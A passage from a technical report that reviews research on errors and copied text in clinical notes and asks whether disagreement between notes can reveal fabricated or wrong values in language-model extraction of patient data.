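The weight that agreement across notes deserves depends on how often the notes are wrong and how much of their text clinicians copied from other notes. Researchers have measured both rates in hospital and clinic records, mostly without language models. Their results roughly indicate how often even a flawless extraction model would find notes that conflict or that agree on something false.

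### Different accounts of the same patient

*Use of Simulation Based on an Electronic Health Records Environment* compared notes on the same simulated visits by five medical scribes, who write notes on a clinician's behalf. The number of items they recorded varied two- to fourfold, and 26% of all items appeared in only one scribe's note. For one case, two scribes recorded examination findings that were not part of the simulation.

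Notes also differ when a patient moves between teams. *Transfers from intensive care unit to hospital ward* covers 7,052 physician notes from 447 patient records. The last intensive care note and the first ward note agreed on only 42% of the issues they listed. Clinicians wrote 97% of these notes by hand, so pasted text cannot have raised the agreement much.

Much of this is omission rather than contradiction, and omissions do not affect concordance as long as the model abstains. However, the more clinicians leave out, the more chances the model has to fabricate.

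Two notes can also give different answers that are both right. A nurse interviewed for *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records* said a doctor might record a patient's chief complaint as pancreatic cancer diagnosed over seven months ago, while the nurses record "a few days post-chemotherapy". Sivaraman and colleagues had a similar problem with cancer stage, because some clinicians record the pathological stage, based on tissue removed at surgery, and others the clinical stage, based on examination and scans. Unless the field's definition specifies which one to extract, the check will report conflicts between two correct values.

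Diagnoses often change within a single admission. *The discrepancy between admission and discharge diagnoses* compared the emergency department's diagnosis with the discharge diagnosis for 493 patients. The two matched fully for 28% of patients, partly for 52% and not at all for 20%. Agreement is therefore 28% if only full matches count and 80% if partial matches also count. Full matches were more common among patients with no other conditions (44%) than among those with more than two (20%). An agreement check will probably flag patients with several conditions more often, even if the model extracts their diagnoses just as accurately.

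Social circumstances are even harder. In *Using Large Language Models to Annotate Complex Cases of Social Determinants*, Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024) searched 25,217 notes from 795 pregnant women for signs of unstable housing. They point out that a patient's housing status can change from note to note, or within one note, which may describe a patient who recently became homeless and has since moved in with family.

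Two annotators labelled 539 of the notes as showing stable housing, current instability, past instability or unknown status. On the quarter of the notes that both labelled, their kappa was only 0.589. One note described the patient as "in the woods" with her boyfriend. Most annotators thought she was probably homeless, but one assumed that she had a cabin. If two people disagree this often about the same note, a conflict between two notes is weak evidence that the model made a mistake. The database is little help in such cases, since only 33 of the 182 patients with current or past instability had a code for it. The team labelled only the most recent note that each search method had flagged for a patient, so the study does not show how often housing status changed.

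### How often the notes are wrong

Researchers need a recording of the encounter to measure errors in the notes themselves. For *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals and compared the conversations with the notes that junior doctors wrote. Of 1,230 points that clinicians rated as important, the notes recorded 67.6% correctly, contradicted 4.1% and omitted 28.3%. One patient said she still felt nauseous, but the notes record her as denying nausea. Another note gives the previous day's output from a stomach tube as 600 mL, although the doctors had said 100 mL. The share of important points recorded correctly ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% among the junior doctors.

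The model can't extract points that were left out of the notes, so the more useful figure for the check is the error rate among points that were recorded, which was 50 out of 882, or 5.7%. If two notes each had a 5.7% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no fact, and the errors were independent, the notes would disagree about 11% of the time even with flawless extraction. Errors in the notes at this rate could easily cause as many conflicts as the model errors that doctors found in Schwethelm and colleagues' extractions. However, the ward-round points were things like drain output, diet changes and theatre bookings, and the error rate may be quite different for a long-standing fact such as age at first seizure.

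Outpatient notes have similar problems. For *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) recorded 49 primary care visits at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics, and pairs of reviewers compared each transcript with the note. Nearly half of the notes contained information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but could not. Some of it may still have been true, since a transcript does not capture what a clinician saw. An earlier study that Weiner and colleagues cite provides firmer evidence. Actors playing scripted patients visited physicians unannounced and secretly recorded the visits. Across 105 visits, the notes omitted 455 findings and contained 181 false ones, about 1.7 per visit.

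Weiner and colleagues suspect that templates are partly to blame. A template can fill in normal physical examination findings before the clinician examines the patient. If the clinician doesn't correct them, the note contains something much like a default answer before any language model processes it. The same template will produce the same false statement at the next visit, so the two notes will agree. The different-patient baseline can help here because the template text will also appear in other patients' notes.

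The highest error counts come from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which audited clinicians' notes from two public collections of consultations. Other researchers use these notes as answer keys. PriMock57 contains British primary care consultations with actors as patients, and ACI-Bench contains simulated American clinic visits. All 53 PriMock57 notes and all 45 ACI-Bench notes in the audit had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how a reader understands or manages the patient.

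A language model audited each consultation using the transcript, the clinician's note and a list of facts that a model had extracted from the transcript and other model calls had checked. It listed every discrepancy, with instructions not to penalise valid paraphrase, and sorted them into four kinds. One kind, "hardened uncertainty", is when the clinician was tentative but the note is definite, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a firm diagnosis.

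| Material discrepancies | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 310 | 185 |
| Error | 139 | 57 |
| Unsupported statement | 60 | 42 |
| Hardened uncertainty | 57 | 36 |
| Total | 566 | 320 |
| Average per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| Average per note, without missing facts | 4.8 | 3.0 |

More than half of the material discrepancies are missing facts, which should lead to abstentions rather than wrong values. The other three kinds, which average 4.8 and 3.0 per note, can produce a wrong value even if the extraction is flawless.

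These figures are probably too high to apply to ordinary records. Fox and colleagues describe their rubric as strict and note that PriMock57's reference notes are brief by design, which inflates the count of missing facts. In a separate test, the method for listing facts recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for other consultations. That test shows the method rarely overlooks something said in a consultation, but it doesn't show that the auditor was right to call so many discrepancies material. Treloar and colleagues' lower error rate is a better guide because people judged real ward rounds, although it comes from only two surgical departments.

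Language models now write clinical notes too. The same study cites a companion audit of three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations. Of 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure, most often missing or incorrect information about allergies or medication. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. If one product drafts all of a patient's notes, it may invent the same kind of finding repeatedly, and the notes will then agree despite being wrong.

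### How much text clinicians copy

Clinicians often start a note from an earlier one. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Wang, Khanna and Najafi, 2017) examined 23,630 hospital progress notes by 460 clinicians. According to a summary by ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation, clinicians typed 18% of the text in a typical note and copied 46%, and the software imported the remaining 36% from templates or other parts of the record.

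Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, looked for repeated text in all 104 million notes that one Pennsylvania health system produced from 2015 to 2020. Their program checked every run of ten consecutive words in each note and marked all ten as duplicates if the same run had already appeared in that patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of all words were duplicates. The method misses paraphrases and edited passages, so it probably understates how much information clinicians carried forward. But it also counts repeated template text as duplication, even if a clinician asked the template's questions again.

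Duplicated text made up most of physicians' progress notes, which clinicians must update at least daily, but much less of notes about single events, such as telephone calls and operations. In the patients with the most notes, the duplicated share approached 60%. Long records therefore tend to be the most repetitive, even though they seem to offer the most evidence for the check.

Steinkamp and colleagues also found that 45.9% of duplicated text came from a note by a different author. Comparing only notes by different clinicians therefore does not ensure that the notes are independent, because one clinician may have copied the other's text. Some of the duplicated text may come from shared templates rather than copying.

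The share of duplicated text rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of the rise may come from the method, because notes from early 2015 had few earlier notes in the collection to match. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using the record system's own log of how each character entered a note. In an intensive care unit in Oregon, the copied share of trainee doctors' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. Copying in senior doctors' notes did not change significantly.

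Grattan and colleagues then checked the copied passages in 173 trainee notes from 2022 against orders, test results and records of medication given. They found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Omissions made up 61% of the errors. Another 28% were statements that contradicted what staff had done, such as "holding quetiapine" for a patient who was still receiving the drug. The remaining 11% were out-of-date statements.

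Notes with a larger share of copied text tended to have more out-of-date statements, though the correlation was weak (0.22). Other kinds of error did not increase with copying. One reviewer did all the checking, and because that reviewer looked only at copied text, the study does not show whether typed text is more accurate. More important for the check, errors were common in the copied text, which is the text that makes notes agree.

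### How one mistake becomes many matching notes

Steinkamp and colleagues warn that duplication creates "viral copies of errata", which spread until nobody can correct them all. A constructed case shows how this affects concordance. A patient has a first seizure at age 4, and a specialist's letter records this correctly. Later, a doctor admitting the patient to hospital mishears the age and writes 14. The model extracts each age as written, so concordance is zero and the check flags the patient.

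Over the next eight days, the ward doctors copy the admission history into each daily progress note, and someone copies it again into the discharge summary. Ten notes now give the patient's age at first seizure as 14, and one gives it as 4. The copies add no evidence about the age, but concordance is (10 × 9) / (11 × 10), or 0.82, which passes a threshold of 0.8. A majority vote picks 14 by ten to one, and a reviewer who looks for the outlier will suspect the only correct note.

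An analyst can look for such copies with the ten-word method and count all the notes that share a passage as one source. The vote then returns to one against one, and the patient is flagged again. However, the method misses reworded copies and can discard good evidence. If a nurse asks about smoking at every admission and records the answer in the same template, the wording will be identical each time, although each answer is new. A log like the one Grattan and colleagues used separates copied text from template text, but researchers who receive only the text of the notes cannot tell them apart.

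Copying can also cause disagreement. Collaborators of Sivaraman and colleagues found that oncologists' notes sometimes contained only fragments of other clinicians' reports, or mistyped versions of them. A mistyped copy will conflict with its original even though both come from a single observation.

### Which notes clinical researchers trust

Concordance gives every note the same weight, but people who extract data by hand trust some notes more than others. Sivaraman and colleagues worked with nine researchers from seven cancer teams over 28 sessions to design an extraction tool. One of those researchers takes the date of diagnosis only from pathology specimens or surgery and would "never pull from the provider note", because it isn't always accurate. Others consider how recent a note is, or whether a result comes from their own hospital or an outside one.

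Some of these judgements apply to parts of a note. One researcher found two conflicting cancer stages in a single pathology report, one in the diagnostic section and the other in the clinical history. The researcher would use the diagnostic section, but could not simply tell the model to ignore the rest, because headings vary between reports. Conflicts like this may be fairly common, since clinicians often repeat a fact within a note. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in their corrected notes and found 32% of them in more than one place. If the model returns only one value per note, a comparison between notes will miss any contradiction within a note.

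Two researchers also said that the latest note often contains everything they need, but old errors accumulate there if clinicians keep copying text forward. The researchers wanted the tool to review more notes and rank the results by the quality of their source. They doubted that software could settle conflicts by itself and expected rules to differ between projects.

These are experienced researchers' opinions, and the study did not measure whether the notes they prefer are more accurate. Still, they suggest a better use of the check than simply accepting the answer most notes give. If one pathology report gives one date of diagnosis and five clinic letters give another, a researcher with these views would open the pathology report first, even though the letters outnumber it.

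### Stable, slowly changing and daily fields

For a stable field such as age at first seizure, errors in the notes themselves may be common enough that a reviewer should not assume the model caused a conflict. Agreement needs more caution, because clinicians are likely to copy the background history from one note to the next. Matching answers from three clinicians who each asked the patient are much better evidence than thirty notes that repeat one admission history. Counting separately taken histories is slower than counting notes, but it is closer to what the probability calculations require.

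For slowly changing fields, such as smoking, housing and cancer stage, copied text can keep an old value in the record after it stops being true. Suppose a patient stops smoking in March. A note in April contains a copied "current smoker", a clinician who asks in May writes "former smoker", and a note in June contains the old text again. The record suggests that the patient stopped and then started again. Since people relapse, a rule that flags only impossible changes, like the one Luo and colleagues applied to smoking histories at Stanford, would not flag this sequence. Comparing only newly written statements would remove the false relapse. For housing, the annotators' disagreements suggest that a team should also test whether two people can apply the definition consistently before running the check.

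For a field that changes daily, such as drain output or ventilator settings, agreement between notes from different days can be a warning that text was copied forward. Grattan and colleagues found "No new imaging" in a note that matched one from two days earlier because the author had carried the text forward, but it was wrong, as the patient had had two X-rays or scans in the previous 24 hours. A better test is to compare the extracted value with an order, measurement or medication record from the same day. If there is none, the next best test is to compare two notes that different people wrote separately that day.

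## Observations of extraction from real patient records

Errors and copied text in the notes limit the check even when the model reads every note perfectly, and in real deployments the model also makes mistakes. Luo and colleagues came closest to running the check on a large scale, although their aim was to correct smoking histories, not to test whether disagreement reveals errors. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, fast Google model, to extract smoking details from 79,408 notes of 4,792 lung cancer patients at Stanford. They added 57,407 smoking entries from the database's structured fields (their methods section gives 58,228). The median patient had 14 smoking records, and 92.7% of patients had at least two.

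### Smoking histories at Stanford

Before the deployment, two annotators labelled 1,183 Stanford notes for seven items, including smoking status, pack-years and the year the patient quit. A third annotator settled their disagreements. On 236 of these notes, which the team had not used to develop prompts, Gemini extracted smoking status correctly 96.6% of the time. Its average accuracy over all seven items was also 96.6%, and rose to 98.4% on 500 notes from Sutter Health, a group of community hospitals in Northern California.

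An abstention counts as correct in these scores when the annotators also found nothing, so a high score for an item that most notes omit can come largely from correct abstentions. The Stanford notes were also unusually informative, because the team selected notes that covered smoking status, duration and quitting. They provide little evidence about what the model does with a note that doesn't mention smoking. The Sutter notes are a better test, since a fifth of them contained only a basic term such as "tobacco", but the article gives no separate error rate for that fifth.

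In the merged histories, 862 patients (18.0%) had at least one implausible change of status, such as from former smoker to never smoker, and 703 of them had two or more. Luo and colleagues corrected these changes with a two-stage set of rules that they call smoothing.

1. Correct each record that contradicts itself. If a record says "never" but gives a quit date, change it to "former". If it says "never" but gives pack-years above zero, replace "never" with the patient's most recent earlier status that isn't "never", or with the closest later one if there is none.
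2. Go through the records in date order and correct implausible changes between them, using earlier quit dates and pack-years to decide which record to change. Repeat until there is nothing left to correct.

A patient's whole smoking history can depend on one number. If the 2012 record lists the patient as "former, 20 pack-years" and the 2014 record lists "never", the rules classify the patient as a former smoker. Without the pack-years, they would classify the patient as a lifelong non-smoker.

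A language model might invent a pack-year figure as easily as a smoking status, so trusting numbers over statuses is less plausible for its output than for forms filled in by staff. If the 20 pack-years were extracted in error, smoothing would spread the error to a correct record. The rules also assume that notes and structured entries are equally reliable, and that repeated information is more likely to be accurate, which is doubtful when text has been copied. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may be too simple.

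Second primary lung cancers, which are new tumours rather than a return of the first, provided a test of whether smoothing helped. Earlier studies had found them more common in patients who met the 2013 US criteria for lung cancer screening. The criteria cover people aged 55 to 80 with at least 30 pack-years who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. With smoothed data, patients who met the criteria at diagnosis had a hazard ratio of 1.76 (*p* = 0.019), meaning that their rate of second cancers was 76% higher than that of other patients. With unsmoothed data, the confidence interval was wider and the association was not statistically significant.

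Luo and colleagues conclude that inconsistent and missing values had hidden a real association. This is reasonable, since random errors in a risk factor usually make its link with disease look weaker. However, the association's reappearance is weak evidence that the individual histories are right, because it can happen while many patients' records remain wrong. The two estimates also may not really differ, even though only one is significant.

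The article does not report a comparison of the smoothed histories with chart review, which would have been a more direct test. The annotators' labels and the published accuracy figures apply to single notes. Luo and colleagues write that smoothing produced "accurate smoking histories", but their evidence is that the implausible changes disappeared. This doesn't show that the histories are accurate, because the algorithm runs until no implausible changes are left, and changing every record to "former" would also remove them.

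### Why 18.0% is not the model's error rate

The 18.0% of patients with an implausible change can include some for whom Gemini made no mistake, because about 42% of the records came from structured fields and the algorithm did not distinguish them from extracted values. If a note says "former" and someone later picks "never" from a menu, the patient is counted even if the model extracted "former" correctly. Smoking records were inconsistent long before language models were used to extract them. An earlier study that Luo and colleagues cite found conflicting smoking statuses for 32% of patients. The article does not report how many of the 862 patients would still have had an implausible change if only the notes had been compared.

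The 18.0% is also a share of patients, while error rates are usually shares of values. A patient with more records has more chances to be counted. If each record had a 1.4% chance of causing an implausible change, independently of the others, about 18% of patients with 14 records would have at least one such change, since 1 − 0.986¹⁴ ≈ 0.18.

The 18.0% of patients with an implausible change also leaves out many errors. Gemini got smoking status wrong in 3.4% of the held-out Stanford notes. If errors at that rate fell at random, 38% of patients with 14 notes would have at least one wrong status, more than twice the share with an implausible change. The two figures are compatible because many errors leave a plausible history. A model that returns "former" for a current smoker's latest note makes the patient appear to have quit, and patients in this cohort did quit. The share who smoked was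 17.4% at diagnosis and 7.7% among the 1,113 patients who were alive and free of a second cancer five years later. The model may also make the same mistake on every note, which produces no change. The 18.0% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of patients with a model error.

### How often audits find unsupported values

Audits, in which people compare extracted values with the source text, measure model errors directly. In 13,744 judgements, doctors working with Schwethelm and colleagues recorded 14 fabrications, or about one in a thousand. They recorded far more omissions (231) and wrong attributes (157), such as an incorrect dose or category.

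Their definition of fabrication covers any item that the source does not support, which this report calls a spurious extraction. In one of their examples, a summary lists two hip replacements and "Stents x2", and the model returned "Coronary Artery Stents". The summary does mention stents, but the model added the detail that they were coronary. Fabrication where the note contains nothing about the field may be even rarer than one in a thousand in these data.

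The task may also keep the rate of invented answers low. The pipeline split each discharge summary into sections and had the model list what each section contained. Listing the drugs in a paragraph about drugs gives a model little opportunity to invent an answer. *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* (2025) had two models list the events described in published case reports. Reviewers found no invented events among 1,517, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. In *CliniCIRCA*, an audit of 52 notes found seven hallucinated events, mostly medications and laboratory values with details that the notes did not fully support.

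The agreement check has the model fill in a named field for every note, including notes that may not document it. For a task of this kind in *Dementia-R1*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, to extract three dementia scores from Korean clinic notes that a model had translated into English. Experts audited 200 notes for each score and found 11 errors in 600 values.

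- In three cases, the note contained the name of the test but no result, and the model supplied one.
- In four cases, the model missed a score that was in the note.
- In four cases, it took the score from the wrong scale. "GDS", for example, can stand for the Global Deterioration Scale, which stages dementia, or the Geriatric Depression Scale.

The fabrication rate was therefore 0.5%, but this is a rough estimate because it is based on only three cases. An earlier round of the audit found other misreadings. In one, the model returned 30 as the score on a 30-point memory and thinking test because the note said "phonemic 8 / 30 secs", the result of a timed word test.

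Kim and colleagues describe the errors as random rather than systematic. Eleven errors are too few to establish this, and some had causes that are likely to recur. A doctor who writes "GDS" for the depression scale will probably do so at every visit. If the model picks the wrong scale each time and the patient's depression score is steady, the wrong values will agree across notes.

Tempus, an American company that sequences tumours and analyses medical records, reported a much higher figure. *Evaluation of large language model (LLM)-based clinical abstraction of Electronic Health Records*, a 2025 conference poster by Manghnani, Mo and colleagues, compared a model-based system with two human abstractors on 222 lung cancer patients, whose records averaged 248 pages. When both abstractors left a field empty, the system returned a value 31.4% of the time.

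The company attributes most of the discrepancies to its rules for the fields, so this rate does not measure fabrication. The biomarker fields were meant for tests by outside laboratories, so the abstractors left out results from Tempus's own tests, but the system often included them. These values would be real test results entered in the wrong field. The system filled in 38.5% of the empty biomarker fields but only 2.8% of the empty diagnosis fields and 2.9% of the empty treatment fields, which fits this explanation. The poster does not report how many of the extra values reviewers traced to a real result, so some may still be fabrications.

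The design may also have encouraged extra answers, because the system tried a second model whenever the first found no answer. The system first gave GPT-4o sixteen short passages from the record. If GPT-4o could not answer from those, the system asked Gemini 1.5 Pro the same question with the whole record as input.

Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) report a rate between these extremes in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*. At Mount Sinai in New York, the medical model MedGemma returned a value where the expert labels had none in 13 of 1,063 cases (1.2%). These cases include every possible combination of variable and value, even those where the experts recorded an answer, so the rate for fields that were really empty must be higher. Some of the 13 values may be correct, though, because experts also miss things in long records.

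### What a low fabrication rate does to the check

With these rates, Bayes' rule gives a very different result than it did when 20% of pairs were fabricated. For age at first seizure in 20 bands, fabricated pairs disagreed 95% of the time and supported pairs about 9.7% of the time. If one pair in a thousand is fabricated, then out of 100,000 pairs, about 95 disagree because of fabrication and about 9,730 for other reasons. Only about 1% of disagreements come from fabrication, so a reviewer would have to check the notes for roughly a hundred disagreements to find one fabricated pair.

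The audits count values rather than pairs. If one value in a thousand is fabricated and the fabrications are spread randomly across notes, either value in a pair could be fabricated, and the share rises to about 2%.

The result also depends on how accurately the model extracts documented values. With fewer misreadings, fabrications make up more of the disagreements.

| Share of pairs that are fabricated | Disagreements due to fabrication, if 95% of supported values are right | Disagreements due to fabrication, if 99% are right |
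|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.7% | 19% |
| 3% | 23% | 60% |
| 20% | 71% | 92% |

The 0.1% row should not be applied to every field. Schwethelm and colleagues measured fabrications as a share of all the items judged, in sections that usually had plenty to extract. For the check, the more useful measure is how often the model returns a value for a note that doesn't document the field. Call this rate *r*, and let *s* be the share of notes that don't document the field. If the model finds every documented value, the fabricated share of the values it returns is

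*sr* / (*sr* + 1 − *s*).

This example sets *r* at 3%, close to the figures for empty diagnosis and treatment fields in the Tempus study. The number is only illustrative, because that study covered whole records rather than single notes and some of the extra values may have been real. If 20% of notes don't document the field, 0.7% of the returned values are fabricated. If 90% don't, as might be true of age at first seizure in a general hospital's notes, 21% are. With the same 20 bands and 95% accuracy on documented values, and fabrications that fall at random, about 13% of disagreements involve a fabrication in the first case and about 86% in the second.

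Even when a model is equally prone to inventing answers for two fields, disagreement between notes can be a good sign of fabrication for one and a poor sign for the other, because clinicians write some facts down more often than others. None of these audits reports how often the model filled in a field from individual notes that did not document it, so we cannot tell from them which case applies to a given field.

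### Direct tests against expert labels

A direct test of the check would need expert labels for several notes per patient and a separate extraction from each note. Researchers could then compare how often extracted values are wrong when a patient's notes disagree and when they agree. No published study appears to do this, including for seizure frequency, onset dates and family history, although a small test could be in an appendix. Several studies collected much of the necessary data.

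Luo and colleagues had the most suitable labels for testing agreement across a patient's notes. Their 1,183 annotated Stanford notes came from 376 patients, with a median of two notes each. They could have checked whether conflicting extractions were wrong more often than matching ones among patients with two or more notes, but the article reports accuracy only for individual notes.

*Automated epilepsy and seizure type phenotyping with pre-trained language models* tested two models on 309 notes labelled by three neurologists, with two of them reading each note. In classifying epilepsy as focal, generalised or other, the better model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, agreed with the final labels about as well as the neurologists agreed with one another. The Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.85 for the model and 0.77 between neurologists. The team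 then ran the model on 77,049 notes from 18,566 patients and assigned each patient a category by majority vote across visits. It did not compare the vote with an expert's judgement of the patient, or report whether patients with split votes had more errors.

The study contains a real example of a default answer. Its second model, an older type called BERT that the team had trained on the labelled notes, was supposed to list all of a patient's seizure types but returned the same list for every note. The different-patient baseline would have revealed this failure without any labels.

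The same team had previously extracted seizure frequency from these notes. Testing that field directly would be harder because seizure frequency really changes between visits. Researchers would have to compare notes about the same period or have experts decide which changes were real.

Onset dates are stable fields, so they suit the check better. In *A natural language processing approach for identifying temporal disease onset information*, Viani, Botelle and colleagues (2021) searched the records of a London mental health trust for the date psychosis began. Annotators marked references to onset in 868 documents from 420 patients. A classifier, built before the current generation of language models, picked out paragraphs likely to describe onset, and the system ranked the dates in them by the classifier's confidence. A correct date was among the top three for 22 of 31 test patients.

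Viani and colleagues did not use repetition to rank the dates, so their results don't show whether a date that appears in several documents is more likely to be right. Their results show how errors arise when a system can return only dates in the text. The system failed for nine patients. For four of them, it selected no paragraph. For four others, it chose a paragraph about the illness that did not describe its onset, such as a later referral to hospital. For the last, it chose a description of the patient's current mental state. Similar misreadings by a language model would cause conflicts between notes even if the model fabricated nothing.

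*Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) also has several notes per patient and clinicians' labels. It tracks clinical features in patients taking a drug for Rett syndrome, a rare genetic disorder. The pipeline marks a feature as present in a given period if the two models' consensus is positive for any note from that period. This rule makes sense for symptoms that a clinician may mention only once, but it ignores conflicts between notes, and one false positive is enough to mark a feature as present. If each of ten notes had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, a patient without the feature would be marked as having it 9.6% of the time.

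The Mount Sinai study comes closest to testing an agreement check on family history. Neuse and colleagues had expert labels for 38 patients with a median of 279 notes each. Their fields included date of diagnosis and family history of Crohn's disease, which are stable or nearly stable. MedGemma was 97% accurate for the date and 87% accurate for family history, but only 70% of its positive family history answers were right, so an agreement check would have had errors to find. The pipeline processed each patient's notes in separate chunks and merged the answers with fixed rules. Neuse and colleagues scored the merged answers and did not report how often answers from different chunks disagreed.

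Neither of the two models tested returned any value for family history of cancer, although the expert labels contained some. Concordance excludes abstentions, so it could not have revealed this failure.

Independent reviewers agreed only 70% of the time, and where they did agree, their answer matched the expert label 81% of the time, so some apparent model errors may be errors in the labels. For each value it finds, the pipeline returns a supporting quotation and the identifier of the source note. If the team kept those intermediate answers, it could test, without labelling more patients, whether disagreement between notes predicts errors, although 38 patients would give only a rough estimate.

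## Controlled comparisons of repeated runs, prompts and models

Researchers have not tested the check directly on separate notes, but they have tested several similar checks. In these experiments, they keep the document fixed and rerun the model, reword the prompt or switch to another model. Because every extraction starts from the same text, any disagreement comes from the model and its instructions rather than from a change in the patient or a conflict between two clinicians, although ambiguous text makes disagreement more likely.

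| What changes | What a disagreement can reveal | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The run | Answers that depend on chance | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| The prompt | Answers that depend on the wording of the question | Mistakes that every wording produces |
| The model | Habits peculiar to one model | Mistakes the models have in common |
| The note | Source errors, real change, and misreadings of one note's wording | Copied errors, and mistakes the model repeats on every note |

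Only a comparison of a patient's notes can reveal an error in the record itself. However, it does not separate record errors from the other causes of disagreement, some of which controlled experiments can measure one at a time.

### Where the idea came from

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Repeated runs give nearly identical answers at a temperature of zero and more varied answers at higher temperatures. Researchers first used this variation to improve answers rather than to find bad ones. The literature review in *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* describes a method called self-consistency, in which a model works through a problem several times by different routes and the user combines the final answers. *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from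 clinical notes* (2026) applies this method to social history. It runs the model three times on each note, keeps the majority answer, and reports better extraction as a result.

SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, adapted the method to detect errors. It compares a model's answer with other answers the same model gives to the same prompt, on the theory that invented details will vary between answers. Semantic entropy, a measure from the same period, groups the answers by meaning, so that "ex-smoker" and "quit smoking" count as one answer, and then calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups.

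Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, tested SelfCheckGPT with two small open models. The method's best version scored 0.92 and 0.90 out of 1 at finding false sentences in biographies written by GPT-3, but only 0.54 and 0.68 on short factual questions. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because the measure depends on how common errors are in each test set. The models in both tests answered from memory, whereas in extraction the model has the note in its input, so stable answers may show only that the text is clear.

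Results in medicine are mixed. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, agreement among repeated answers separated right from wrong answers well for three recent models, while the models' stated confidence gave inconsistent results. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) found that consistency could track accuracy closely on average but still rank individual errors poorly, with a ranking score of 0.584, where 0.5 is chance. A team could therefore estimate its overall error rate well and have almost no idea which answers to review. One reason is that some wrong answers recur in every sample, and *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these are no rarer in larger models.

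### Running one model again

The most detailed recent test of extraction uses research papers. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, gave seven models 18 articles about how calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein. Each model read each article five times and extracted seven items, including temperature, species and binding strength. Across the models, 76.4% of items were right in all five runs, 19.2% were right in only some, and 4.4% were wrong in all five. Rerunning a model does not reliably expose the errors in that last group.

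A single run can also misrepresent a model's performance. Kimi K2.6 scored 95.2% in one run and between 78.4% and 80.2% in the other four. Averaged over the seven models, the published scores for the majority of five runs are about 2.3 percentage points above the mean single-run scores. Kimi gained 6.5 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost slightly.

The models found the binding strengths in at least 99% of cases but identified the protein preparation correctly in only 80.7%. They were more reliable at finding a number than at working out which experiment it belonged to. Clinical notes pose a similar problem when they give a patient's age at several events and the model has to extract the age at the first seizure.

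Romanov and colleagues then tested whether disagreement between runs predicts errors. The models answered 23 yes-or-no questions about each of ten papers on brain organoids, small clusters of lab-grown brain tissue. Two scientists answered the same questions and disagreed on 20.9% of them, so the comparison covers only the questions they agreed on. When all five runs of a model gave the same answer, that answer matched the scientists' 93.2% of the time. The match rate for the majority answer fell to 65.0% when only one run differed and to 55.2% when two did.

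A reviewer who checked only the cases where the runs disagreed would have missed many errors. The majority answer matched the scientists' answer 89.2% of the time overall. If that average covers the same models and questions as the other figures, nearly nine in ten answers must have been unanimous, and a little over half of the wrong majority answers came from unanimous runs. Gemini was the most variable model but not the least accurate. Its five runs all matched in only 81.7% of assessments, yet its majority answer agreed with the scientists 91.8% of the time.

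### Rewording the prompt

Murin tested how prompt wording affects extraction from clinical notes, using discharge summaries from the MIMIC-IV hospital database. Three prompts asked for the same fields. One described the task in prose, one told the model to quote the evidence before answering, and one was a questionnaire. Murin ran all three with a small and a large version of GPT-5.4 on the same 1,500 summaries. The temperature was zero, so random sampling should explain little of the disagreement.

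Seventeen of the fields were flags with the values "yes", "no" and "not documented", covering facts such as kidney injury, financial hardship and a palliative care consultation. The median kappa between prompts was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one. Most of the disagreement was about whether a note recorded a finding as absent or did not mention it. In a larger set of 6,500 summaries, merging "no" with "not documented" removed 68.6% of the 24,523 disagreements between prompts. On the 1,500 summaries, merging raised the median kappa to 0.81 for the small model and 0.91 for the large one.

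The two models therefore looked equally stable only because of the answer scheme. With "no" and "not documented" merged, the large model was clearly more stable in deciding whether a finding was present. For some flags, it was less stable in distinguishing a finding the note denied from one it didn't mention. On kidney injury, its kappa was 39.7 points below the small model's with three values and 6.1 points above it with two. Murin at one point attributes such reversals to the small model confusing "no" with "not documented", but on these figures the large model seems to be the one confusing them.

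A prompt's wording can create a default answer. For mental status, the model more often returned "intact" with the questionnaire prompt on notes where it returned "not documented" with the evidence-first prompt. If a team used the questionnaire prompt on several notes that never mention mental status, the matching "intact" answers would look like agreement between clinicians.

Tuning prompts until they agree also risks making their answers more alike without making them more accurate. Before the main comparison, Murin used an automated procedure to rewrite the questionnaire prompt, because it often produced different answers from the other two prompts. This cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75, and the change held up on notes that the procedure had not used. Murin had no expert labels to test whether the answers were also more accurate, and presents agreement only as a measure of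 stability.

### What to do with abstentions

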